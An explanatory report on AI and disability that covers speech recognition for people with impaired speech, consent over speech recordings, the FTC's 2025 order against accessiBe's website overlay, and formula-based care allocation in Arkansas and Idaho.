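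App makers could also build in safeguards beyond a disclaimer. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes a prescription reader for the general public. In its October 2026 version, the app rejected a photo and asked for another when the confidence of its text recognition fell below 0.87. It discarded any medicine whose name did not appear in the recognised text, and replaced the model's doses with numbers found near the name. It then showed the result as a suggestion for the user to accept or dismiss. The early steps would suit a blind user well, but the last one requires someone who can see the prescription.

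## Speech recognition for people with impaired speech

Speech recognition reached most people as a general-purpose product, and it failed many speakers with disabilities, including some who need it because they cannot use a keyboard. Someone whose phone misunderstands their speech usually notices at once but often can't do much about it, because the recogniser was trained on other people's voices. Google and the University of Illinois later collected recordings of people with impaired speech. Developers can use these to build a recogniser for one person, which is assistive AI, or add them to the training data of products that everyone uses.

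### Why these voices are hard to recognise

A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts. In training, the model predicts the text of each recording, and a program adjusts the model to make the words in the transcript more likely. The model gradually learns which sounds go with which words, and which words tend to follow one another. Whisper, a recogniser that anyone can download from OpenAI, learned from 680,000 hours of audio, according to *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025). If few of the voices in the training data resemble the user's, the model has had little chance to link the user's sounds to words.

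Dysarthria is impaired speech caused by weak or poorly controlled speech muscles, for instance after a stroke or in people with cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the nerves that control movement. Consonants become imprecise, vowels shift and the pace varies. *EasyCall corpus* (2021), which presents a collection of dysarthric speech, gives the example of a speaker who has trouble with "st" and says something close to "top" for "stop". A recogniser that transcribes those sounds accurately will write the wrong word.

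People who stutter repeat sounds or words, stretch them, or get stuck on them, and a recogniser may transcribe the fragments as words they did not say. Deaf people who speak may hear little of their own voice. Raja Kushalnagar of Gallaudet University, which teaches deaf and hard-of-hearing students, links this to the distinctive features of their speech in an announcement by the Speech Accessibility Project (2026), the Illinois collection.

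For years, speech recognition systems had little impaired speech to learn from. Between 2008 and 2023, the largest public English collection suitable for training and testing them on dysarthric speech held 22 hours of speech from 16 speakers. Zheng and colleagues note that over the same period, the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech and five for other speech.

### Word error rate

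To score a recogniser, researchers line up its output with a correct transcript and count the wrong, missing and added words:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words spoken

Zheng and colleagues give the example of a person who says "how do you spell exercise". One system transcribes this as "how do you feel exercise", which has one wrong word out of five, an error rate of 20%. Another transcribes it as "how to spell exercise", which replaces "do" with "to" and omits "you". Its error rate is 40%, although a reader would understand it better. On a scale that Zheng and colleagues fitted to human judgements of meaning, "how to spell exercise" scores 90% and "how do you feel exercise" scores 42%.

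The word error rate can exceed 100% because words the system adds count as errors. One system in the *EasyCall* test averaged 135% on dysarthric speakers and 27% on healthy ones. Many researchers now cap the rate for each recording at 100%.

The acceptable word error rate depends on the task. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets* (2021) reports that about 80% of home commands to Google Assistant succeeded when the word error rate was 15%. Its 20% target for conversation was an assumption.

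### Project Euphonia and the Illinois recordings

Google's Project Euphonia asked people with speech disabilities to read phrases aloud, such as commands for household devices. By 2021 it had over a million recordings from more than 1,000 people, and *Assessing ASR Model Quality on Disordered Speech using BERTScore* (2022) reports a total of over 1,300 hours. *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech* (2021) describes a sample of 100 speakers, of whom 31% had ALS, 21% Down syndrome and 13% cerebral palsy.

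Much of the early work built a separate model for each speaker. In *A Scalable Model Specialization Framework for Training and Inference using Submodels* (2022), Google's standard recogniser had an average word error rate of 50.5% on 128 Euphonia speakers. Personal models cut it to 15.3%, but the speakers had recorded an average of 2,154 phrases each.

Other developers could not use Euphonia's recordings because the consent participants signed does not let Google share them publicly. Participants can, however, request their own recordings (Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan, 2024, *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*).

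The Speech Accessibility Project collects speech recordings so that they can be shared. The University of Illinois runs it with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It began recruiting people with Parkinson's in April 2023 and added people with Down syndrome, ALS, cerebral palsy or a past stroke that November. By May 2026 it was also recruiting people who stutter and people who are deaf or hard of hearing. Participants read out commands and sentences from novels, and answer questions such as "How would you spend a rainy day?" They receive $180 in Amazon vouchers for 600 recordings.

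The Speech Accessibility Project reports that about 2,000 people had sent in recordings by the end of September 2025. The current data package holds 1,090 hours of recordings from about 1,130 participants. Companies, researchers and non-profits can apply for access with a one-page proposal and a signed agreement. About 65 organisations use the data, according to the project's *Conduct research through the project* page.

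In a 2025 challenge, 22 outside teams trained speech recognisers on an early release of the shared recordings and tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. Whisper, without further training, had an error rate of 17.8%, and the winning team reached 8.1%. About three-quarters of the audio came from people with Parkinson's, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the recognisers work for people with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome.

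### What training changes, by severity

Tobin and colleagues tested whether the Euphonia recordings could improve a mainstream product. They retrained Google's Universal Speech Model, which recognises more than 100 languages, on about 1,160 hours of the recordings and roughly 100,000 hours of other transcribed speech. In *The Universal Personalizer*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model behind Google's chat assistant, on both Euphonia and Illinois data. With each new recording, they also gave it 19 transcribed samples of the same person's speech. The table shows word error rates for Euphonia speakers who were not in either model's training data.

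| Severity | Universal Speech Model before | After adding Euphonia recordings | Trained Gemini with 19 samples of the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10.7% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| Moderate | 29.5% | 19.6% | 11.2% |
| Severe | 48.1% | 31.3% | 26.7% |

Adding the recordings cut errors by about a third at every level of severity. If 15% is the highest acceptable error rate for home commands, people with mild impairments could already use the older model, and people with moderate ones could use only the trained Gemini. The error rate for people with severe impairments stayed well above that limit. From the older trained system to the newer one, the error rate fell by more than 40% for people with mild and moderate impairments but by only 15% for people with severe ones.

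The retrained Universal Speech Model did as well as before on ordinary speech in English and 18 other languages. Tobin and colleagues conclude that developers could easily include recordings of impaired speech when they train general recognisers, and their figures support this. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Agarwal and colleagues started from, had received no training on dysarthric speech, years after Google had collected the Euphonia recordings. Its error rate on Euphonia speakers was 35.8%. Microsoft has announced accuracy gains of 18% to 60% from the Illinois data, but this range is too wide to interpret without knowing which speakers gained most.

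### One person's model or everyone's

Speech recognisers still work best when tuned to the individual speaker. When Tobin and colleagues compared approaches on the same recordings, a small recogniser had an error rate of 38.2% before further training, 26.4% after training on many Euphonia speakers, and 11.3% when tuned to each person. The much larger Universal Speech Model, trained on many speakers, reached 17.5%.

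A personal model requires the most work from its users, who may have little stamina. Someone with ALS may record hundreds of phrases to train one, then find that their speech has changed and the model no longer fits it. A model built for many speakers works immediately, and the user doesn't have to maintain it.

Agarwal and colleagues offer a compromise, a single model for everyone that adapts to samples of the speaker's voice supplied with each request. Its error rate on Euphonia was 16.3% without samples, 11.3% with five and 9.5% with 19. Five samples of somebody else's voice raised the rate to 18.8%, which suggests that the model was using features of the individual voice. On the smaller set of recordings that allowed a comparison with personal models, its error rate was 13.9%, compared with 11.3% for the personal models.

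People can also build their own recognisers with Euphonia's open-source toolkit, which includes a phone app for recording phrases and code for tuning an open model to one speaker. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) argues that word error rate alone is not enough to judge whether a recogniser is useful to a person with a speech disorder.

### Chat assistants do no better on severe dysarthria

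A chat assistant might cope well with unclear speech because it can use context to guess a word. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested this in September 2025 on 732 recordings of eight people with dysarthria, using eight commercial services without any special training. The results for five of the services follow.

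| Service | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

The chat models, in the last three rows, did worse than the two conventional recognisers on severe speech. GPT-4o did badly partly because it sometimes switched to another language. A plain instruction to transcribe the English words cut its error rate on severe speech to 52.9%, but the same kind of instruction did not reliably help the Gemini models. Only two speakers had mild dysarthria and two had moderate. The severity labels come from the collection itself, so "mild" may not mean the same thing here as in the Euphonia table.

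Newer systems do somewhat better on a larger sample. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) tested 25 systems on 11,218 Illinois recordings in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*. The best, from the Chinese Qwen family, had an error rate of 13.4% without special training, and Whisper had 14.4%. Errors still rose sharply with the severity of the speech impairment.

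Moure and colleagues gave ten models the speaker's diagnosis and a clinician's ratings of the speech. Nine did no better or got worse. The tenth improved, but any prompt that asked for a transcript had the same effect, because without instructions the model described the audio instead of transcribing it. Two models did about as well with another person's clinical details as with the correct ones. Training worked far better, cutting one model's error rate from 13.9% to 6.7%. Even after training, the correct clinical details gave at most a 0.4-point advantage over wrong ones. A company that wants to serve customers with dysarthria therefore has little technical reason to ask for their diagnosis.

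None of these tests gives a separate figure for deaf speakers, whose recordings the Illinois project has only recently begun to collect.

### Two correct transcripts of a stutter

Researchers testing speech recognition on stuttered speech must first decide what counts as an error. If someone says "I I want to uhmm go", a transcript can keep every sound or give only the intended sentence. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 recognisers both ways on 3,430 samples from interviews with people who stutter.

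| Recogniser | Error against the intended words | Error against every sound |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary | 13.9% | 22.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.1% | 25.0% |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% | 17.2% |

Canary and Whisper choose each word partly from the words they have already transcribed, which tends to smooth out repetitions. NVIDIA's CTC model relies more on the sound at each moment, so it keeps more of the stutter. Smoothing can badly distort what a person said. One speaker got stuck several times on the first sound of "therapy", and Canary transcribed this as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat."

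Some people who stutter want transcripts to keep their repetitions. In *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026), a study in which people who stutter helped to design rules for labelling their speech, participants welcomed verbatim transcripts for reasons of identity and advocacy. StammerTalk, a community of Chinese speakers who stutter, used verbatim transcripts for its collection of Mandarin speech. Gong, Xue and colleagues (2024) report in *AS-70* that further training on this collection improved several recognisers.

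Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech therapists for *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*. For communication, the people who stutter preferred transcripts of what they meant to say, while the therapists wanted every sound transcribed for assessment. A system can meet both needs if it lets the user choose. Someone dictating an email has no use for the repetitions, but may want them in an interview archive or in captions. Disabled users already rate captions as accurate less often than other users do.

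The same researchers reviewed 228 papers on technology for stuttered speech and found that 170 focused on identifying stuttering, for instance by classifying types of repetition. Fewer than a fifth reported working with people who stutter or with therapists. *Cripping AI* (2026) criticises the medical outlook behind such work and treats stuttering as part of the diversity of speech. How much a person stutters changes with the listener, the purpose and the place, so a single severity score can misrepresent them.

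### Consent and control over the recordings

A recording of impaired speech can reveal a diagnosis even if it carries no name. Every speaker in the Illinois releases before June 2024 had Parkinson's, so anyone who recognised a voice there would learn of the illness. The Speech Accessibility Project withholds each person's age, gender, race and region, and users of the data must promise not to identify anyone or pass on the recordings. If a participant withdraws, the project emails users to tell them to delete that person's data, according to its *FAQ on using our data*. The FAQ does not mention models already trained on the recordings.

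People who stutter want protections that continue after they consent to share their speech data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Govern With, Not For*, surveyed 83 people who stutter in China and 66 in the United States. Both groups gave high ratings, around 4 to 4.4 out of 5, to easy deletion, regular updates on how others use the data, checks on who receives it, and a channel for questions. Payment mattered least among the reasons for contributing. Respondents were most willing to share with universities and stuttering charities, and more hesitant about companies and the media. American respondents rated the use of their speech to improve technology at 4.32, but its use in developing commercial products at 3.20.

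Those two uses are hard to separate, because most people encounter speech recognition in a company's product. The Illinois project allows commercial development and sends recordings to the five companies that support it. It could hardly improve their products without sharing the recordings, but a participant who agrees to their use for better recognition may still object to other uses, such as software that detects a stutter in a job applicant.

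Community groups try to keep such decisions with the speakers. Li and Wu, in *I Want to Publicize My Stutter*, describe how StammerTalk's members collected and curated their own recordings. AImpower.org, a US non-profit, recruits people who stutter for the Illinois project and presents itself as their advocate there. It has also collected its own recordings, paying participants in Britain £35, according to Stamma's *Company seeks stammering samples to train AI*.

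Small groups often lack the money and legal help they need to control how their recordings are used. One organiser told Li and colleagues that ChatGPT wrote most of the release form for a public library of stuttered voices, and that he had not considered that a technology company might want the recordings. The organisers of a Mandarin collection needed nearly a year to arrange sharing with researchers abroad. Several advocates wanted tiered consent, so that a person could agree to audio but not video, or to research but not open publication.

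Google keeps the Euphonia recordings, the University of Illinois licenses its collection to approved users, and StammerTalk's members decide what happens to theirs. Google's arrangement limits exposure but prevents competitors from using the recordings to build better recognisers. Wider sharing spreads the benefits but makes misuse harder to trace.

State privacy laws also prevent residents of Illinois, Texas and Washington from taking part in the University of Illinois's Speech Accessibility Project. The project's *Frequently asked questions* page does not name the laws.

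### Must a voice-only service work for these speakers?

Under Britain's anticipatory duty, a bank whose telephone line accepts only spoken answers would probably have to offer customers with dysarthria a keypad, a text channel or a member of staff. The maker of a smart speaker might not have to do the same if Binns and Kirkham are right that a company need not offer an alternative to a product that is itself an AI system.

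A customer could also argue that the quality of the recognition amounts to indirect discrimination, since the company trains its recogniser in a way that leaves one group with far more errors. Published error rates would help show the disadvantage, and the company would then have to justify its choice. The results of Tobin and colleagues weaken the obvious defence, that catering for a minority would be costly or make the product worse for everyone else, because about 1% more training data cut errors by a third without harming other users. It is uncertain how far a court would accept this argument, particularly against a small company with no access to such data.

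People who cannot speak at all may be locked out of voice systems however accurate these become, as Guo and colleagues pointed out in 2019. In practice, the systems also shut out many people with severe dysarthria, for whom even the trained Gemini got more than a quarter of the words wrong. Both groups need services that also offer typing, touch or a call to a person.

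## accessiBe and the automatic repair of websites

An accessibility overlay is software that alters a website's pages as visitors load them, so that the owner does not have to rebuild the site. It is sold as help for disabled people, but the website's owner chooses and pays for it, whereas blind people choose which app describes their photos and can drop one that lets them down. If an overlay fails, a visitor may be unable to buy goods or book an appointment, and the owner may never hear about it. The best-documented case is accessWidget, an overlay sold by the Israeli company accessiBe. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against the company in 2025.

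### What the script does to a page

The website's owner adds a single line of code that makes each visitor's browser fetch a script from the vendor. Perkins Access, an accessibility consultancy, distinguishes toolbars that let visitors change the text size or contrast from scripts that repair faults in the background while the page loads. accessWidget does both. According to advertising quoted in the FTC's *Complaint*, the toolbar met about 30% of the WCAG requirements immediately, and an AI process dealt with the other 70% within 48 hours.

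Suppose a shop page has a photo of a steak and a basket icon, neither with a text label. A screen reader works from the page's code, so it may announce the icon only as "button" and read out a file name for the photo. The accessiBe script searches the code for missing labels and generates likely ones. It might use an image-recognition model to label the photo "steak on a white plate", and the icon's shape and the names in the surrounding code to label the icon "basket". The script adds both labels to the copy of the page in the visitor's browser, where the screen reader picks them up. The shop's own files don't change, so the faults return if the owner cancels the subscription.

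The guess about the basket icon is probably right, because that icon nearly always means the same thing. The photo is harder to label, because a shopper wants to know the cut and the weight, which may not be visible. The FTC alleged that on sites running accessWidget, pictures of filet mignon and bison fillets carried labels such as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" and "gluten-free item".

Other faults lie in how the page behaves. When the shopper presses the basket button, the number beside it changes from 0 to 1. A screen reader announces this change only if the code marks it to be announced, and the script would have to detect that the number matters. If the shopper then pays on another company's domain, the script does not run there, because each subscription covers one domain.

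An overlay can also damage parts of a page that worked. Screen readers can already identify a properly coded button, but overlays add ARIA, extra code that describes page elements to assistive software and overrides the original description. Specification.website's *Accessibility overlays* explains that this can confuse a screen reader that previously handled the page correctly. The same guide warns that overlays send the vendor data on visitors' assistive technology, so a person may reveal a disability just by opening a page. Some users block overlays. Adrian Roselli, a web accessibility specialist and persistent critic of overlays, points to tools and guides for doing so in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe* (2025).

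### What accessiBe promised and what the FTC alleged

accessiBe sold most of its subscriptions for $490 a year. One video promised that every business could meet WCAG and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main US law against disability discrimination, within 48 hours. The law generally looks to the middle of WCAG's three levels, called AA, and a site reaches it only by meeting every criterion that applies at that level and the one below. A site that meets 70% of the criteria therefore does not comply, and a single form that traps a keyboard user is enough to fail it.

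The FTC set the advertising against manual tests of sites that had installed the product.

| accessiBe's claim | Faults the FTC alleged on sites running accessWidget |
|---|---|
| Accurate descriptions of images | Labels such as "img_4534 scaled", and galleries with no labels at all |
| Keyboard navigation | Reservation forms in which keyboard users could not change the month |
| Working forms and buttons | A mortgage calculator whose 20% down payment a screen reader read as "text" |
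| Working menus | A dessert tab announced as selected while the page showed appetizers |

The FTC cited failures in "a number of instances" without giving a rate. That was enough because accessiBe had promised compliance for any website. The FTC also did not establish that accessWidget had caused the faults, many of which the sites probably had already. The most damaging evidence came from accessiBe's own testers, who had checked sites by hand and found errors on nearly all of them.

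A second set of allegations concerned paid reviews. accessiBe paid $1,900 for a favourable review on Webdesigner Depot in September 2020 and approved the text before it appeared. The site added a small note about the partnership at the end only after readers complained. accessiBe also paid $850 for an article on uxplanet.org. It sometimes asked publishers to leave out the word "sponsored", and it hired a marketing firm to produce similar reviews and push criticism down Google's search results.

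### The order of April 2025

On 3 January 2025 the commissioners voted 5–0 to accept a proposed settlement. They made it final on 21 April, by a vote of 3–0, after a public comment period. The FTC's *Decision and Order* required accessiBe, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations, to pay $1,000,000. The order lasts at least 20 years.

The FTC settlement bars accessiBe from claiming that an automated tool can make any website meet WCAG, or keep it compliant as the content changes, unless the company has reliable evidence, such as objective tests by qualified people. The company needs the same kind of evidence for any other claim about what its automated tools achieve. accessiBe may not present paid reviews as independent, and must disclose its ties to people who endorse its products. The settlement does not ban the product, but accessiBe must tell customers before they pay that the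 product will not repair pages on other domains that do not use it. Each violation can cost up to $51,744, according to the FTC's announcement.

In *Our response to the FTC settlement*, accessiBe maintains that the FTC never challenged its technology's ability to make websites comply with the ADA. This is narrowly correct, since the charges concerned WCAG. But the complaint lists pages of faults in menus, forms and images, which the technology was supposed to repair. accessiBe also says that the allegations are outdated because they rely largely on information from 2019 to 2022, and that outside experts could not reproduce many of the errors. Newer tests of overlays are relevant to that defence.

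### What users and auditors found

Makati, Tigwell and Shinohara surveyed 47 blind and low-vision people and interviewed 12 for *The Promise and Pitfalls of Web Accessibility Overlays* (2024). Shinohara summarised the study in *Accessibility overlays can make websites less accessible* (2024), published by CREATE, a University of Washington research centre. As many as 42% of respondents had stopped using websites with overlays, most often because the site had become less accessible. Of the 34 who rated the tools, 16 chose "not at all effective", eight "not very", seven "somewhat" and three "very". The summary overstates this result by calling the verdict overwhelmingly "not at all effective", since fewer than half chose that answer, though 24 of the 34 gave one of the two lowest ratings.

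The interviews help explain the ratings. Some overlays have their own screen reader mode, which clashed with the software participants already used. Participants could not always avoid sites with overlays, because some belonged to utility companies. A few participants did benefit from changing the font size or contrast.

WebAIM's *Survey of Web Accessibility Practitioners #3 Results*, an older and larger survey, had similar findings. It drew 758 responses in January 2021 from people who work on accessibility. WebAIM reports that 67% of those who answered rated overlays not at all or not very effective, as did 72% of respondents with disabilities. The sample was uncontrolled, and practitioners have a professional stake because overlays compete with their work. Daniela Kubesch bought overlays and tested them with 21 visually impaired people. The products fell short for the participants, but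 they hoped overlays would become useful.

Audits, unlike surveys, don't depend on who chooses to respond. For *Evaluating AI-Powered Website Accessibility Overlays* (2025), Hartman and Gorichanaz built two websites, planted known faults in them and ran three AI overlays on each. Automated checks showed improved accessibility, but the researchers still found major faults when they tested the pages with a keyboard and a screen reader. The overlays did best on image labels and form fields, though with substantial drawbacks. *Future Imperfect*, a fuller version published in June 2026, reports that numerous severe errors remained even on pages that an overlay had rated "100% compliant".

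accessiBe may therefore have a point about the age of the FTC's image labels, because image recognition has improved a great deal since 2022. Its defence is weaker on navigation, where the errors that matter most to a keyboard user have outlasted that improvement. The checkers' verdict also matters to the owner, who usually sees the report and not the page as a screen reader presents it.

### Lawsuits against sites with overlays

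Vendors also sell overlays as protection from lawsuits. UsableNet, which sells accessibility services, counted more than 1,000 suits in 2024 against sites that used overlays, according to Designsensory's *Are accessibility overlays a fix or a flop?*. The newsletter Fighting Talk, citing the same data, reports that about a quarter of that year's suits named the widget itself as a barrier. The law firm Fredrikson notes that plaintiffs have sued scores of accessiBe's customers.

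These counts show that an overlay does not prevent lawsuits, but they do not support critics' frequent claim that it attracts them. accessiBe alone reports that more than 100,000 websites use its product, so 1,000 suits would affect under 1% of those sites even if every suit involved one of them. To tell whether an overlay raises or lowers the risk, researchers would need the lawsuit rate for similar sites without one.

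accessiBe answers that no customer has ever lost a court case because accessWidget failed to support their site's accessibility. A business that pays to settle has not lost a case, so the record says little about the cost of being sued. At least one settlement rejected the technology outright. The payroll company ADP agreed in its settlement that overlays would not suffice, as Roselli (2022), in *Overlays Underwhelm at ID24*, reports. That agreement defined accessibility as independent access for blind people to the same information, with equivalent ease of use.

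### Is partial repair better than none?

Vendors' more modest defence is that a partly repaired site is better than an unrepaired one. AAAnow, which sells an overlay called ARTY, argued along these lines in 2025. Roselli (2025) replied in *#ARTY Could Get You Sued* that nobody should use an overlay, whoever makes it.

The defence holds for some repairs. A correct label on a search box helps, and so does larger text, although browsers can already enlarge it. But tasks on a website involve a series of steps. If five barriers each prevent a blind shopper from completing an order and the script removes four, the shopper still cannot buy anything and has spent more time trying.

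The comparison with an unrepaired page also leaves out visitors' own tools, such as the AI descriptions in Android's screen reader. Once an overlay has labelled the steak "brown bread", the image has a text alternative, so the visitor's software may not try to describe it. Without a label, a blind person can at least tell that something is missing. The people who left because a site had become harder to use are direct evidence against the vendors' defence, though there were few of them.

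The effect of an overlay depends largely on what the site's owner would otherwise have done. *Future Imperfect* and other research suggest that owners may trust a vendor's compliance report without checking it, and the literature review in *From Struggle to Success* (2026) lists a false sense of compliance among the harms of overlays. An owner who believes that the site complies has little reason to repair it. But a small shop with $490 to spend might otherwise have done nothing, and none of these studies measured how many owners put off a proper repair. *From Struggle to Success* proposes an assistant called AskEase, which guides a screen reader user through the page step by step without changing it. The visitor decides whether to use such a tool and can switch it off.

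### The market since the order

accessiBe still sells accessWidget. Its website now describes the product as "supporting ADA compliance and WCAG conformance", a softer promise than automatic compliance, and offers manual audits and testing by disabled people for what automation cannot do. It has also moved towards repairing the code itself. In September 2026 accessiBe (2026) announced Code Agent, a trial feature of accessFlow, its tool for software developers. A fault corrected in the site's own code stays corrected when the subscription ends, and the developer can test the change before visitors meet it.

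The order binds only accessiBe, and other firms still sell widgets. *#Accesstive Will Get You Sued* (Roselli, 2025) describes a newcomer, linked to a German web agency, that was offering an "AI-Powered" widget in 2025. Demand is unlikely to disappear while AI coding tools write inaccessible pages and owners facing legal deadlines look for something cheap.

### Why consumer law could act, and for whom

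The FTC enforces a law against deceptive business practices, which requires a company to have evidence for its claims when it makes them. The agency therefore did not have to prove discrimination or find a disabled person willing to sue, and accessiBe's claim could be tested against WCAG. The case began with a complaint to the agency, according to the Law Office of Lainey Feingold, a disability rights lawyer. By November 2022 the FTC had told accessiBe what it was investigating.

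The consumers this law protected were the businesses that bought the product. The order requires accessiBe to give the FTC the information it needs to compensate "all purchasers or subscribers". One million dollars would refund a year's standard subscription for about 2,040 of them. During the comment period, one accessibility company asked for a larger payment and another asked for a settlement that reflected the harm to disabled people. The FTC (2025) replied to both that the order gave comprehensive relief, and left it unchanged.

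Some buyers have gone to court themselves. *Accessibility Tool Procurement* (November 2026) describes a class action that a New York dermatology practice filed in June 2024. The practice had paid $490 for an overlay and renewed it a year later, and it says it relied on the vendor's promises about accessibility and the ADA.

The order gives blind visitors no refund, and it does not require accessiBe or its customers to repair any pages. Under its rule about other domains, a shop must be told before paying that the overlay will not work on an outside checkout, but this does not help a shopper who gets stuck there. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, takes no position on whether the ADA makes the shop responsible for such pages and leaves that question to other agencies.

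The visitor's remedy is a discrimination claim against the website's owner. Plaintiffs filed 160 such cases in US federal courts in October 2026, according to Accessibility.com's *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026). In a sample of 92 cases, plaintiffs alleged in 96% that the site did not work with a screen reader, and in 90% they asked the court to order the owner to fix it. Repeat plaintiffs brought 97% of them, so this remedy depends on a small number of people willing to sue repeatedly.

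## Care hours set by formula in Arkansas and Australia

Several government agencies now use a formula, instead of leaving the decision to a nurse or planner, to set how much help they will pay for with tasks such as getting out of bed. These formulas affect disabled people disproportionately because almost everyone they score is disabled or frail. People who rely on this help cannot turn to another government for it.

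The formulas are much simpler than a model trained on millions of examples, and a clerk could apply one by hand. But the disputes about them involve questions that any trained model would also raise, such as who may overrule the result and what reasons the agency must give.

### From answers to hours

An assessor works through a questionnaire with the disabled person about everyday tasks, health and living arrangements. Software scores the answers and sorts people into groups with similar needs. The agency has decided in advance how many hours of care each group gets.

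Sorting people into groups is partly a technical matter, since researchers can test whether the members of a group need similar amounts of care. The number of hours assigned to each group also depends on how much the agency is willing to spend. The person receiving the result sees only one number and cannot tell how each decision affected it.

Suppose an agency scores how much help a person needs with bathing, dressing, using the toilet, moving from bed to chair, and eating. Each task scores from 0 points, if the person needs no help, to 4, if someone else does the whole task. The total determines the person's weekly hours of care.

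| Total score | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 10 |
| 6–10 | 18 |
| 11–15 | 30 |
| 16–20 | 42 |

A woman scores 4 for bathing, 4 for dressing, 3 for using the toilet, 3 for moving and 2 for eating. Her total of 16 gives her 42 hours of care a week. A year later, a different assessor sees her push one arm into a sleeve and gives her 3 for dressing. Her total falls to 15 and her care to 30 hours, a loss of about an hour and three-quarters a day. A neighbour who improves by four points, from 20 to 16, loses no hours.

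Small mistakes therefore matter most to people near the edge of a group. If an assessor has a 10% chance of scoring each task one point too low, and never scores too high, the woman has a 41% chance of ending up in the lower group. Somebody with a total of 18 would need at least three such mistakes in one visit, which has a chance of under 1%. Real assessors also score too high, which can move people just below a line into a higher group. The two kinds of mistake may cancel out over a whole programme, but the woman could still end up in the wrong group.

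### Arkansas replaces its nurses' judgement

Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, pays attendants in Arkansas to help older people and adults with physical disabilities at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*, the department had used ArPath, a computerised questionnaire, since 2013, but only to decide who was eligible. In January 2016 it merged two home care programmes into one, ARChoices. Federal officials approved the merger on the understanding that the state would start allocating hours with "an objective tool". The department chose a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorted people by their ArPath answers.

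Many of the programme's 8,800 recipients lost hours of help with tasks such as dressing and bathing, according to Arkansas Online. One was Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whom Colin Lecher interviewed for The Verge in 2018. A nurse had given her 56 hours a week. After the change she got 32, although her condition had not improved. Dobbs, who needs help to get out of bed and use the toilet, lost nearly three and a half hours of care a day.

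Lecher also described two errors that emerged in court. The company that installed the software had used a version that left out diabetes problems, and the program mishandled cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error gave wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly too few hours. The company had not noticed, and recipients could hardly have found the error from a letter stating their number of hours.

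Some faults lay in the assessment questions. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who fought the formula, told Lecher about an assessor who recorded that a man had no foot problems because his foot had been amputated. The answer is literally true, but any program that treats foot problems as a sign of need will underestimate the care he needs. A nurse who was free to set the hours could have taken the amputation into account.

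### What the Arkansas courts decided

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, went to federal court in 2016 after the department reduced their care, according to a July 2016 order by Judge D.P. Marshall. In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six other recipients sued in state court, alleging that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of the Arkansas Supreme Court's November 2017 ruling in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. That average covers only people who had enough reason to sue, so it is weak evidence of how much the average recipient lost.

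The seven argued that the department had adopted the formula improperly, without giving the public fair notice that it would replace the nurses' judgement or a fair chance to comment. They did not ask the court to decide how many hours they needed. The trial judge blocked the formula for the seven while the case continued, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order. In May 2018 the judge barred the department from using the formula at all.

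The department then issued an emergency rule, but the trial judge blocked that too and held the department in contempt. In April 2019 the Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding because issuing a new rule had not violated the express terms of the judge's order (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). Chief Justice Kemp dissented, writing that the department "appears to have circumvented the circuit court's May 14 order". A week before the contempt ruling, the court had dismissed the department's appeal against the ban itself because the department had adopted a new rule and the trial judge had lifted the ban, so nothing remained to decide (Womack, 2019, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*).

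Ledgerwood and the other plaintiffs gained time, and the state gave up its first formula. But when plaintiffs win on procedure, the agency can still follow the procedure properly and adopt another formula, perhaps a worse one. The Supreme Court was never asked whether 32 hours a week is enough for someone like Dobbs.

Discrimination law was poorly suited to these cases because a claim of disparate impact usually compares a protected group with everyone else, and almost everyone subject to the formula was disabled. People with cerebral palsy could have compared themselves with other recipients, but only after somebody had found the coding error. The US Supreme Court's 1999 decision in *Olmstead v. L.C.* treats needless confinement in an institution as discrimination. It offers another legal route to people whose care has fallen so low that they may have to move to a nursing home.

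### Idaho's formula and the data behind it

Idaho's Medicaid programme for adults with developmental disabilities gives each person an annual budget, and the services in their plan cannot cost more than that unless they appeal. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action over those budgets, a federal court described how they are calculated. An assessor ticks boxes by hand on an inventory of about six pages, covering matters such as the type of disability, the need for nursing, and help with feeding and dressing. The assessor then copies the answers into a computer form with fields such as "Feeding" and "Toileting", and software calculates the budget (*K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, a 2014 ruling). Mistakes can occur in the copying as well as in the assessment.

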